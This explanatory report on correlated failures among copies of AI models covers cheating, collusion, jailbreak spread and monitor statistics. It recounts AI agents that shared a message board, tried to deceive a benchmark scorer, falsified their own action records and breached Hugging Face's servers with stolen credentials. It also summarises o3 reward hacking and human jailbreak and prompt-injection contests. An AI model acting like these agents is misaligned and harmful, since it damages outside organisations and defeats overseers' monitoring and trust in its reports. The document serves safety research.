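In December 2025, a participant in a course at BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, spent a week trying to reproduce the result. With the original instructions, o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs, as judged by a second model. Adding a sentence that told o3 it couldn't just copy the reference model and had to train its own made no difference. When the added sentence instead warned that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in 3 of 10 runs.

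With only ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 100% with the original instructions, and from about 7% to 65% with the warning. But if the warning had no effect, a difference this large would appear only about 0.3% of the time. The participant tested one task, relied on one judge and didn't know why one sentence worked and the other failed.

Runs therefore behave alike when they share both a model and a type of situation, which includes the wording of the prompt. An operator who knows only that o3 cheats in 0.7% of runs on a broad suite would expect about 7 cases among 1,000 copies. If all 1,000 copies receive a task like the one from RE-Bench, nearly all of them may cheat. If the operator adds the warning and the true rate is 30%, about 300 will cheat, and chance would rarely change that total by more than 30.

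Prompts can spread a shared behaviour or break it up. Many deployed copies start from the same company-written instructions, so a single change of wording shifts all of them together. Customers who write their own instructions create more variety, but no one has measured how much of it affects behaviour that a monitor should catch.

The runs don't show whether a monitor would have missed the cheating. The BlueDot participant's judge found it every time in the original condition, and the counts would omit any cases the judge overlooked.

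### An experiment with 18,000 missions

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) directly measured how often two copies of a model fail together. They preregistered the main experiment, fixing the hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before collecting results. The experiment consisted of 18,000 missions, which were small retail and finance jobs such as applying a refund policy, checking a transaction against a limit or including a required disclaimer. Ordinary code scored each result, so no AI judge could introduce errors.

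Each mission went to two agents, and the second received the first one's output. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and a model from a different vendor in the rest.

| Second agent | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Correlation | Odds ratio |
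|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% | 0.92 | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor (Ministral 8B) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% | 0.75 | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor (Gemma 3 12B) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.5% | 0.82 | 107 |

At least one of two copies of the same model failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 (90%) of them. If the copies had failed independently at the same rates, that share would have been about 24%. The second copy failed 92% of the time when the first failed, compared with 1.4% when the first succeeded.

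Using a different model as the second agent reduced the association between the two agents' failures. The effect of a different vendor is less clear. The odds ratio didn't differ significantly between the two vendors. This measure divides the odds that the second agent fails after the first fails by the odds that it fails after the first succeeds, and it doesn't depend on how often each agent fails overall. The share of joint failures was higher for the model from the other vendor than for Ministral 8B, which is from the same vendor as Mistral Small, but mostly because Ministral 8B is weaker and often failed alone. The authors had predicted that a different vendor would reduce the association further, and they report that the prediction failed. With only one model from each vendor, the experiment can't settle whether vendors matter in general.

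Shared weights explain only part of the 90%. Two different models also failed together in most missions where either failed, perhaps because some missions were hard for any model of this size. Running the agents in sequence may also have contributed, because a bad output from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. Errors shared by different models matter more for combinations of monitors.

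Bhardwaj and colleagues addressed the second problem with smaller experiments in which the agents worked separately and never saw each other's output. In one experiment, with about 1,300 missions per condition, two copies of the same model both failed in 83% of the missions where either failed. The share was 62% for the pair from the same vendor and 64% for the pair from different vendors. This gives a cleaner estimate of what shared weights add. The experiment also had two agents that ran Mistral Small in every condition, and their share stayed between 83% and 85%. If something else had changed between conditions, such as the mix of missions, their share would probably have changed too.

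Another result shows why the type of situation matters so much. The researchers checked whether an agent that failed one mission was more likely to fail the next, which was usually a different job. The correlation between consecutive missions was never more than about 0.05 in either direction, compared with 0.92 for two copies of one model on the same mission. The near-zero figure describes variation around a failure rate that the researchers had measured, so an operator who hasn't measured that rate still faces the uncertainty about r described earlier.

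The 90% figure may not apply to other models. An additional test used Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, as the first agent and Mistral Small as the second. Grok 4.5 failed in 1.7% of missions and Mistral Small in 5.9%, and both failed in 29% of the missions where either did. Because the agents were different models, the test doesn't show how often two copies of Grok 4.5 would fail together. It does show that the share of joint failures depends heavily on how often the agents fail and whether they fail at similar rates.

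The experiment has other limits, most of which the authors list. They are independent researchers who wrote both the agents' rules and the code that scored the agents. They ran the conditions one after another on a single day, and chose the odds ratio as their leading measure after seeing that the planned measure was sensitive to failure rates. The models they substituted differed from Mistral Small in ability as well as identity. The researchers also set the temperature to 0.2, which makes copies more alike.

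The failures were ordinary mistakes, which is the main limit on what they show about evasion. A model that can't apply a refund policy will probably fail every time that policy comes up. Deception depends more on how a model interprets its circumstances, and the cases Anthropic examined suggest that this interpretation can change with the session's history. Copies might therefore differ more in when they deceive than in which ordinary mistakes they make.

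### Shared errors and independent noise

The probability model in the previous section assumed that attempts are independent once the hidden rate is fixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested a similar assumption with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. The paper measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer that is 100 times too high has an error of 2.

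For each model, they split the error of answer k to question j into three parts:

error_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

Here μ is the model's overall bias, c_j is the additional error shared by all its answers to question j, and u_jk is the noise in one answer. If a model's answers to a question are on average 100 times too high, averaging more of them cancels the noise but leaves the estimate 100 times too high.

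For the typical model, variation in the shared part from question to question made up 90.6% of the variance in errors. The remaining noise was almost independent, with a correlation between two answers from the same team on the same question that ranged from −0.01 to 0.03 across models. Teams of 30 copies so did little better than a single copy. Averaging their answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas it would have reduced it by 74% to 79% if the answers had been unbiased on every question. By the formula for effective sample size, 30 answers with a correlation of 0.906 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

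This fits the hidden-rate model well. Copies of one model don't need to communicate or imitate one another for their errors to coincide, because each question acts as its own hidden common cause. Once the question and the prompt are fixed, there is no extra link between the copies.

The study also tested the effect of prompts by accident. Some runs used an older wording of the instructions and others a revised one, and every member of a team received the same version. When Fortuna and Bertalanič ignored this difference, the correlation between teammates' leftover errors appeared to be as high as 0.65 in one model, but it nearly vanished once they accounted for the wording. A shared prompt can therefore make copies' errors correlate, as shared weights can.

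Raising the temperature to make the copies less alike changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. In another test, copies read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds. This reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but did not reduce the error the copies shared.

Here too, the shared part may have sources other than the weights. Answers from different models to the same question had a correlation of 0.59, and the researchers could not tell how much of this came from similar training text and how much from the questions themselves. The models were also fairly small, and their errors were in estimation. The study supports the structure of the probability model, but its results can't be used to set ρ for a deception monitor.

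### From shared mistakes to shared evasion

The experiments above measured mistakes, similar answers and cheating, but not how often a deployed monitor missed the same deception in many copies. Training a model against a detector can make it more honest or teach it to evade the detector, and every copy of the model will share the result.

No public evidence yet shows that all copies of a deployed model share a learned evasion strategy. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the agents exchanged messages while they ran, so their similar behaviour doesn't show how much each had already learned in training.

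## How a strategy spreads between running copies: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Copies of a model can also pass a strategy to each other while they run. If one copy finds a way past a monitor and tells the others, they can all use it, even if none of them learned it in training.

Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a strategy that always gets past the monitor. If the copies can't communicate, an average of 0.01 copies find and use it. Now suppose any copy that finds it tells the rest, and 90% of them adopt it. The chance that at least one copy finds it is about 1%, and about 900 copies then use it, so the average rises to about 9. Correlation left the average number of misses unchanged in the earlier examples, but here communication multiplies it by about 900.

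The misses also become strongly correlated. Let d be the chance that some copy finds the strategy and a the share of copies that adopt it. Each copy's hidden miss rate is then a with probability d, and otherwise close to zero. Putting this into the formula ρ = Var(r) / [m(1 − m)] gives

ρ = a(1 − d) / (1 − ad)

which is about 0.9 in the example. For a rare discovery, ρ is roughly the share of copies that adopt it. Doubling the number of copies roughly quadruples the average number of misses, because twice as many copies are searching and twice as many can use what one of them finds.

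Isolating copies of a model should stop a strategy that spreads by message, because the strategy starts in one copy and reaches only those in contact with it, though these may include copies of a different model. Isolation does not remove a strategy that all the copies learned in training. At OpenAI in July 2026, isolation failed, and investigators later reconstructed much of what the agents did.

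### From one request for help to an attack by hundreds

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Starting on 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents running several different models. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they could all reach the same internal service for downloading software. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used this service to post a request for ideas that other agents could read.

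Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted 53 agents posting within three hours of the first message and 76 within six. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many joined after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July.

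Within an hour of the first message, one agent had suggested a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. The agents believed that the benchmark's automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they spent most of their effort trying to deceive it. Some looked for information about the scorer on Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% that day. In total, about 700 agents took part in the attack.

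### What 700 out of 1,200 measures

The 700 participants make up very different shares of different groups.

| Group | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched, if there were 20,000 to 50,000 | 1.4% to 3.5% |
| The roughly 1,200 agents that used the board | 58% |
| The 533 agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | over 90% |

The 58% includes agents that stopped running before the attack began. The figure of over 90% is closest to the adoption share a in the formula, although Wijk and colleagues caution that some of these agents may have taken part only briefly.

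None of the three rows gives a rate for the model. The first gives only a rough idea of scale, because the exact number of agents launched isn't public. It also doesn't measure willingness, because an agent that never found the board had no attack to join or refuse. OpenAI selected most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts by searching for the board's address, so the dataset leaves out agents that never came across it. Few agents seem to have found the board, but nearly all of those that did adopted what the others were doing.

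With ρ = 0.9, the 700 participants also have an effective sample size of only about 1.1. The incident therefore provides something closer to one independent observation than 700 for estimating how often a group of such agents would attack an outside company.

Rerunning the tests would give a better estimate, but the investigators had no access to the internal research model behind most of the attack. Their transcripts covered well over 95% of the board's activity by author, but some were missing parts, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

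### How alike the agents were

Most of the agents on the board were there for the same reason, which was that they were working on a task no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the benchmark had 198 such tasks out of 898, or 22%. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI had allowed them more reasoning. The behaviour depended heavily on the situation, as did o3's cheating on one RE-Bench task.

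The instructions probably mattered as well. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI describes similar experiments with Codex as preliminary. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the company didn't publish the prompt it had given the agents. This makes it hard to say how much of the agents' similarity came from the prompt's wording.

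The agents also shared a mistaken belief that OpenAI's scorer checked how they had obtained their answers. They had taken this idea from the benchmark's published paper, and they spent days using the board to work on getting round the check. Because there was no such check, they could have passed by submitting the answers they had already worked out.

The two reports differ on how important this belief was. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't check these labels closely and found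 the two motives hard to separate, so the accounts may differ less than they seem to.

Agents with similar aims did different things. One became a coordinator and sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Other agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks. A monitor that looked for many copies taking the same action could have missed this division of labour.

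A few agents held back. One recognised the activity on Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Judging by its handle, the objector was the agent that had found the way into Hugging Face's servers. Messages can therefore spread restraint as well as an attack, though Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

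These examples come from transcripts and are not a count of refusals. Up to 10% of the 533 agents didn't join, but some may have been busy with their own tasks.

The two models may have differed more than individual copies did. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI searched transcripts for the board's address and found 1,074 agents running the internal model and 122 running GPT-5.6 Sol. If those numbers roughly match the board's users, about 62% of the users running the internal model joined the attack, compared with about 29% of those running GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference could also come from when the agents started or how long OpenAI let them run, so it is weak evidence that one model was more prone to join than the other.

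### Whether the agents got past a monitor

A strategy spread through hundreds of agents in this incident, but the incident doesn't show a working deception monitor missing them one after another. OpenAI had used chain-of-thought monitoring mainly on its internal coding agents and paid less attention to research tests like these.

One alert reached staff before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using an earlier message board. They decided the test didn't need to stop, which was a failure of human judgement rather than of detection.

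OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the early activity and alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company was assessing its own monitor and already knew the details of the incident. But the agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would have had plenty of evidence. When agents reason this openly, a strategy that spreads widely gives the monitor more chances to detect it. The monitor's misses become correlated only if the strategy also evades the monitor.

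The agents tampered with records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All of these cases were small, obvious tests. The search missed at least one known case, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. The agents' stated aim was nearly always to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found little sign that the agents tried to deceive people.

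OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Yet the investigators found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators explain the discrepancy. It matters because a monitor that relied on a record the agents could alter might fail for every agent that had learned to alter it.

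### Habits from training and methods from the board

The agents seem to have learned in training to look for one another. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes left notes in shared systems during training, which other agents found and used to collaborate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one of the internal model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

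The boards' history fits this explanation. Agents had used a board since May, and OpenAI cleared it by 6 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), agents recreated it two days later by a completely different mechanism. They did so twice, and the agent that started the main board didn't know that others had set up a smaller one about five hours earlier. Agents from other companies have reportedly built similar boards, so the tendency may not be limited to one set of weights.

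Specific methods were more likely to spread by copying. At least three agents appear to have falsified their records before the method became popular, but theirs didn't catch on. Another agent then posted a version that was ready to use, and at least 30 agents had used the technique successfully by the end of 9 July. Without the board, a few agents would probably still have discovered it, but many of the 96 might not have. (The reconstructed times could be wrong, in which case the three may not have been first.)

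Shared weights may also have made copying easier. Agents often understood messages that seemed to lack essential context, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Shared training and communication can therefore reinforce each other as sources of correlation. Training makes copies inclined to communicate and perhaps quick to understand one another, and communication lets all of them use what any one discovers.

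A method can also outlast the agents that found it and pass to another model. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent read protected data on Hugging Face with a credential it had taken from the board. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in the download service and used it to regain administrator access. These agents ran a different internal model, which OpenAI says was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

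## How human jailbreaks vary in skill and spread

People can also spread a jailbreak by posting it for others to see. But someone has to discover it first, and few people can do that against a strong defence. The best evidence of how few comes from bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to break its system, and from public competitions.

Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. A weapons project raises many questions, and a person without scientific training would need detailed, correct answers to most of them.

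### Bounties with few winners

For the first bounty on its classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people, from university professors to newcomers, and counted 183 of them as active. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, they spent about 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. The best participant answered six of the ten, across all their reports, in detail similar to an unguarded model's.

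The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far stricter than anything a company could deploy. Anthropic also found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited its grading method, so real successes were probably even rarer than the scores suggest.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demo with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline.

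Four participants are 1.2% of 339. The share among everyone who tried may be lower. Anthropic's chart shows exactly 339 users passing the first level, so the 339 may leave out people who failed there.

A bounty can easily miss people this rare. If one participant in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 has a 58% chance of including no such person. The results of the bounty and the demo are therefore compatible, even if the two systems were equally hard to break. A company would need about 1,000 participants for a 95% chance of including at least one person who can find a universal jailbreak. If success depends mainly on who is searching, recruiting more people helps more than adding hours from the same people.

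*Constitutional Classifiers* also estimates how much the safeguards would hinder a project with many steps. Its illustrative model gives an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's record, and treats the steps as independent, which the paper lists as a simplification. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step project is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because a jailbreak that works on one step tends to work on the others. If an attacker had a 60% chance of having a jailbreak that worked on every step, and otherwise got nothing, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 60%.

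### Later rounds and small numbers

Cunningham and colleagues report bounty results for four generations of the system, with rewards of up to $35,000 in the later rounds. They define a high-risk jailbreak as one that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Answered all eight questions |
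|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Light classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks against the first system took an average of 27 hours to find, by the finders' own estimates, and the one against the second took 100 hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the last system and found only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours.

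The trend is encouraging but depends on very few finds. If the first and last systems were equally hard to break, their 14 finds would favour the last system this strongly about 15% of the time. That calculation treats the finds as independent, so the evidence is even weaker if one person made several of the 13. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems.

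A zero in the last column does not guarantee that a system has no universal jailbreaks. Experts outside the bounty found some for the third system, although this took them substantial effort and automated tools.

### Skill in open competitions

The share of people who count as skilled depends on how hard the defence is to beat. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, and Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training platform, held a ten-day contest with 11 challenges in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task. About 34% solved the last and hardest challenge, compared with about 1% in Anthropic's demo.

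Larger competitions have focused on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that make an AI agent break its rules. An indirect prompt injection hides the instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with the UK's AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which succeeded.

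A later Gray Swan contest covered only indirect injections, and most scenarios required the agent's final answer to hide what had happened. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

That is an average of 19 successes per participant, but a few people contributed far more than the rest. Dziemian and colleagues describe contributions as following a Pareto distribution and warn that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

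Reusable methods came from even fewer people. The researchers looked for groups of near-identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and described the five largest. Four of these each came from a single participant. One person's template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These four people's templates make up at most a few per cent of the successes, so most successful attacks were more specialised.

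For some models, successful attacks rose sharply after someone discovered a template of this kind. Such a rise can therefore come from one person reusing a private method, even when hundreds of people are attacking. Competitors for prize money have little reason to share such a method during the contest.

### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the strength of safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing leading models (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, December 2025), states that the team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Davies (2025) adds comparisons between types of request and between companies in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work.

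| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, different types of request | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Much of the difference in the first row comes from whether the experts could use an existing jailbreak. They broke the older model in about ten minutes with a publicly known one, but had to invent one for the newer model, which took about seven hours. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others may be able to find and apply it in minutes, even if it took hours to invent.

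Davies calls time a rough metric. The figures come from one specialist team, so they don't show how search times vary among attackers. AISI expects a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the one against the newer model. The estimates from Anthropic's bounties are longer than AISI's, but they cover different systems and rely on participants' reports, so the gap can't be attributed to skill alone.

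Both sources attribute the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, especially against biological misuse. The same model may still be easy to jailbreak for other requests, such as help with a scam.

### Skill relative to the target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) examined whether an attacker's success depends on its capability relative to its target's. They used language models to imitate human jailbreakers, since one model can attack many targets under the same conditions. The study covered more than 600 attacker-target pairs, four attack methods and 50 harmful requests. An attacker succeeded on a request if any of up to 25 tries worked.

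The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker answers a share A correctly and the target a share T, the gap is

δ = ln(A/(1 − A)) − ln(T/(1 − T))

The median fit across targets, leaving out a few early Llama models that fitted poorly, gives a success rate of

σ(1.73·δ − 0.79)

where σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, as in the probe formula earlier. An attacker with the same score as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. Against a target that scores 90%, an attacker that scores 70% succeeds on only about 4%. If the target improves to 95%, an attacker that scores 90% drops from 31% to about 11%.

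If human attackers follow a similar curve, people who often succeed could be only modestly more able than people who almost never do. Panfilov and colleagues assume a human attacker scores 89.8% and forecast that human jailbreaking will become less effective as models improve.

This forecast is much less certain than the experiment. A test score may be a poor measure of a person's talent for jailbreaking, and people can reuse a trick from one request on the next. Attackers' success also correlated more strongly with scores in the social sciences than with scores in science and engineering. The researchers suggest that persuasion may matter, but the correlation doesn't prove it.

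A target model's capability seems to matter less against human attackers. Using data from the first Gray Swan contest, AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success, which also explains about 10% of the variation and wasn't statistically significant with 13 models. The early Llama models in the capability-gap study are consistent with this, since they resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Human attackers may succeed less often as models become more capable, but so far the effort companies put into safeguards seems to matter more.

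### Where jailbreaks circulate and how long they last

The best-known early data on how jailbreaks spread come from *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper named after a widely copied jailbreak. It covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on forums, chat servers and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Over that year, posting shifted from online communities towards the prompt-sharing sites. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. Five prompts worked about 95% of the time on the models then behind ChatGPT, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

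Those models are now old, and companies have since added defences. In Anthropic's first bounty, none of the successful reports used the well-known public jailbreaks that still worked on unguarded models. But AISI's ten-minute success used a public method, and the institute found in its latest tests that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems.

Companies now also look for jailbreaks so they can fix them. Davies says his team reports the attacks it finds to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and works with them on fixes. AISI credits part of the recent progress to faster discovery and repair. There is much less published data on how long a repair takes than on how long an attack takes.

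The time needed to fix a flaw probably depends on its type. One report in Anthropic's first bounty looked like a universal jailbreak but turned out to exploit a software error, which let a little text through after the classifier had flagged it. A company can fix such an error once for everybody. A weakness in the classifier itself may require new training or a new design, as when Anthropic replaced separate classifiers for requests and responses with one that reads both together.

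Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't fix the copies that other people run. Those people can also switch off any separate classifier, so a jailbreak may keep working for as long as anyone uses the model.

### Failed attempts as warnings

Discovering a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, and a company can see the failures that happen on its own system. In its first bounty, Anthropic counted participants as active only if they had made at least 15 requests and its classifiers had blocked them at least three times. In the demo, Anthropic could observe five days of attempts before anyone cleared every level. The company left the classifiers unchanged that week, but says that in real use it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

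A company can also ban those users. A banned attacker may open a new account or practise on another company's model, but that practice may not help much against the strongest models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

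An attacker who wants to beat the most robust model may therefore have to practise on it, where its developer can watch. This evidence is indirect. The contest tested the models' own resistance, since the organisers had asked for companies' additional filters to be off. Someone who designed an attack to transfer between models might also do better.

Failures also provide data for training and testing classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreakers. They included only people whose attempts had never been used to train classifiers, which implies that other people's attempts had been. Separating the data by person is sensible because one person's attempts often resemble each other, so using them in both training and testing could make the measured detection rate too high.

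A bounty gathers jailbreaks from people who approach the problem differently, before a malicious attacker finds the same weaknesses. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty used a wide range of techniques. They submitted four successful reports on the hardest question and over 30 on the easiest.

Failed attempts during the search for a jailbreak can draw attention to its inventor. People who copy the finished jailbreak may give no such warning, because they can succeed on the first try. A strategy that a model learned in training has the same advantage. Any failed attempts happened before the company deployed the copies, so they may never reach the monitor used in deployment.

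### When many people use one method

A published jailbreak can link people's successes as strongly as a message board linked the agents at OpenAI. Suppose 1,000 people attack a classifier, spread evenly over a month. There is a 10% chance that someone publishes a universal jailbreak on the first day, in which case half of the people will use it, and no other attack works. If the company never repairs the weakness, 500 people succeed in a month with a jailbreak and nobody succeeds in a month without one, so the average is 50 successes a month.

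The formula for agents that share a discovery applies here with one addition. Let d be the chance of publication, a the share of attackers who use the jailbreak, and w the fraction of the month during which it works. Then

ρ = aw(1 − d) / (1 − awd)

Without a repair, w is 1 and ρ is 0.47. If the company repairs the weakness after one day, w is 1/30 and ρ falls to 0.015. About 17 people then succeed in a month that has a jailbreak, and the average across all months falls to 1.7. The standard deviation of the number of successes is still about four times what it would be if people succeeded independently.

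A quick repair leaves fewer attackers time to use the same method, though it doesn't make the attackers more diverse. It helps less if everyone attacks on the first day, as copies of a model started together might.

A copied jailbreak doesn't always work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, some failed because a model's responses vary by chance. At least half still worked on the more robust Claude and GPT models. If each try has an independent 50% chance of success, a person who tries five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, so this variation offers little protection unless the company stops the person after the first failures.

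AI tools could make people's attacks more alike even if nobody publishes a jailbreak. Some participants in Anthropic's first bounty used other language models to develop their attacks. In the capability-gap study, stronger models were better attackers, and Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best AI attackers matched experienced human jailbreakers. A newcomer who uses such a model may gain much of its ability but also repeat its usual methods. If 1,000 newcomers ask the same model for a jailbreak, their attacks resemble the output of 1,000 sessions of that model more than the work of 1,000 separate people. The share of attackers who rely on the model then replaces *a* in the formula.

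The evidence for this convergence is indirect. People can still choose different targets, reject the tool's suggestions and add their own ideas, which would weaken the correlation. They can also converge without AI. The fifth of the reusable templates in the injection contest came from nine participants, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that they may have arrived at similar templates because they knew the same published techniques.

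A company can prepare for a widely available jailbreaking tool by running it against its own classifier before attackers do. Anthropic already uses language models to generate attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks, and trains its classifiers on the results. If attackers all use that kind of tool, their similarity helps the company, because one fix may stop many of them. But it helps the attackers if the tool finds a weakness that the company's own tests missed.

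## What a measured detection rate says about a model with a shared strategy

A company can test a deception monitor on 10,000 transcripts and still learn little, because all of them may use the same few strategies. Repeating a test reduces error from chance differences between runs, but it doesn't show how the monitor would handle a strategy that never came up.

### Counting independent tests

Suppose a test consists of n deceptive transcripts in equal groups of k, and each group contains repeated runs of one scenario. Misses within a group have correlation ρ, and the groups are independent of one another. The measured miss rate is then as uncertain as if it came from a smaller number of independent transcripts, the effective sample size:

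n_eff = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The bracketed term is the same as in the earlier variance formula, except that it uses the size of a group instead of the total number of attempts. For 20 scenarios with 500 runs each and ρ = 0.5, the term is 250.5, so the 10,000 transcripts give about as much information as 40 independent ones.

The loss is easiest to see when the monitor has caught every test case. A monitor with miss rate m catches N independent cases in a row with probability (1 − m)^N, which is about 5% when m is 3/N. Statisticians therefore use 3/N as a rough 95% upper bound on the miss rate after N tests without a miss.

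| 20 scenarios, 500 runs each, no misses | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 196 | 1.5% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 40 | 7.5% |
| ρ = 1 | 20 | 15% |

An operator who ignored the grouping would report a bound of 0.03% when the right figure was 7.5%. The operator also cannot estimate ρ from a perfect record, because the estimate depends on whether misses occur together. The operator has to take ρ from other experiments or report the bound for several values of ρ.

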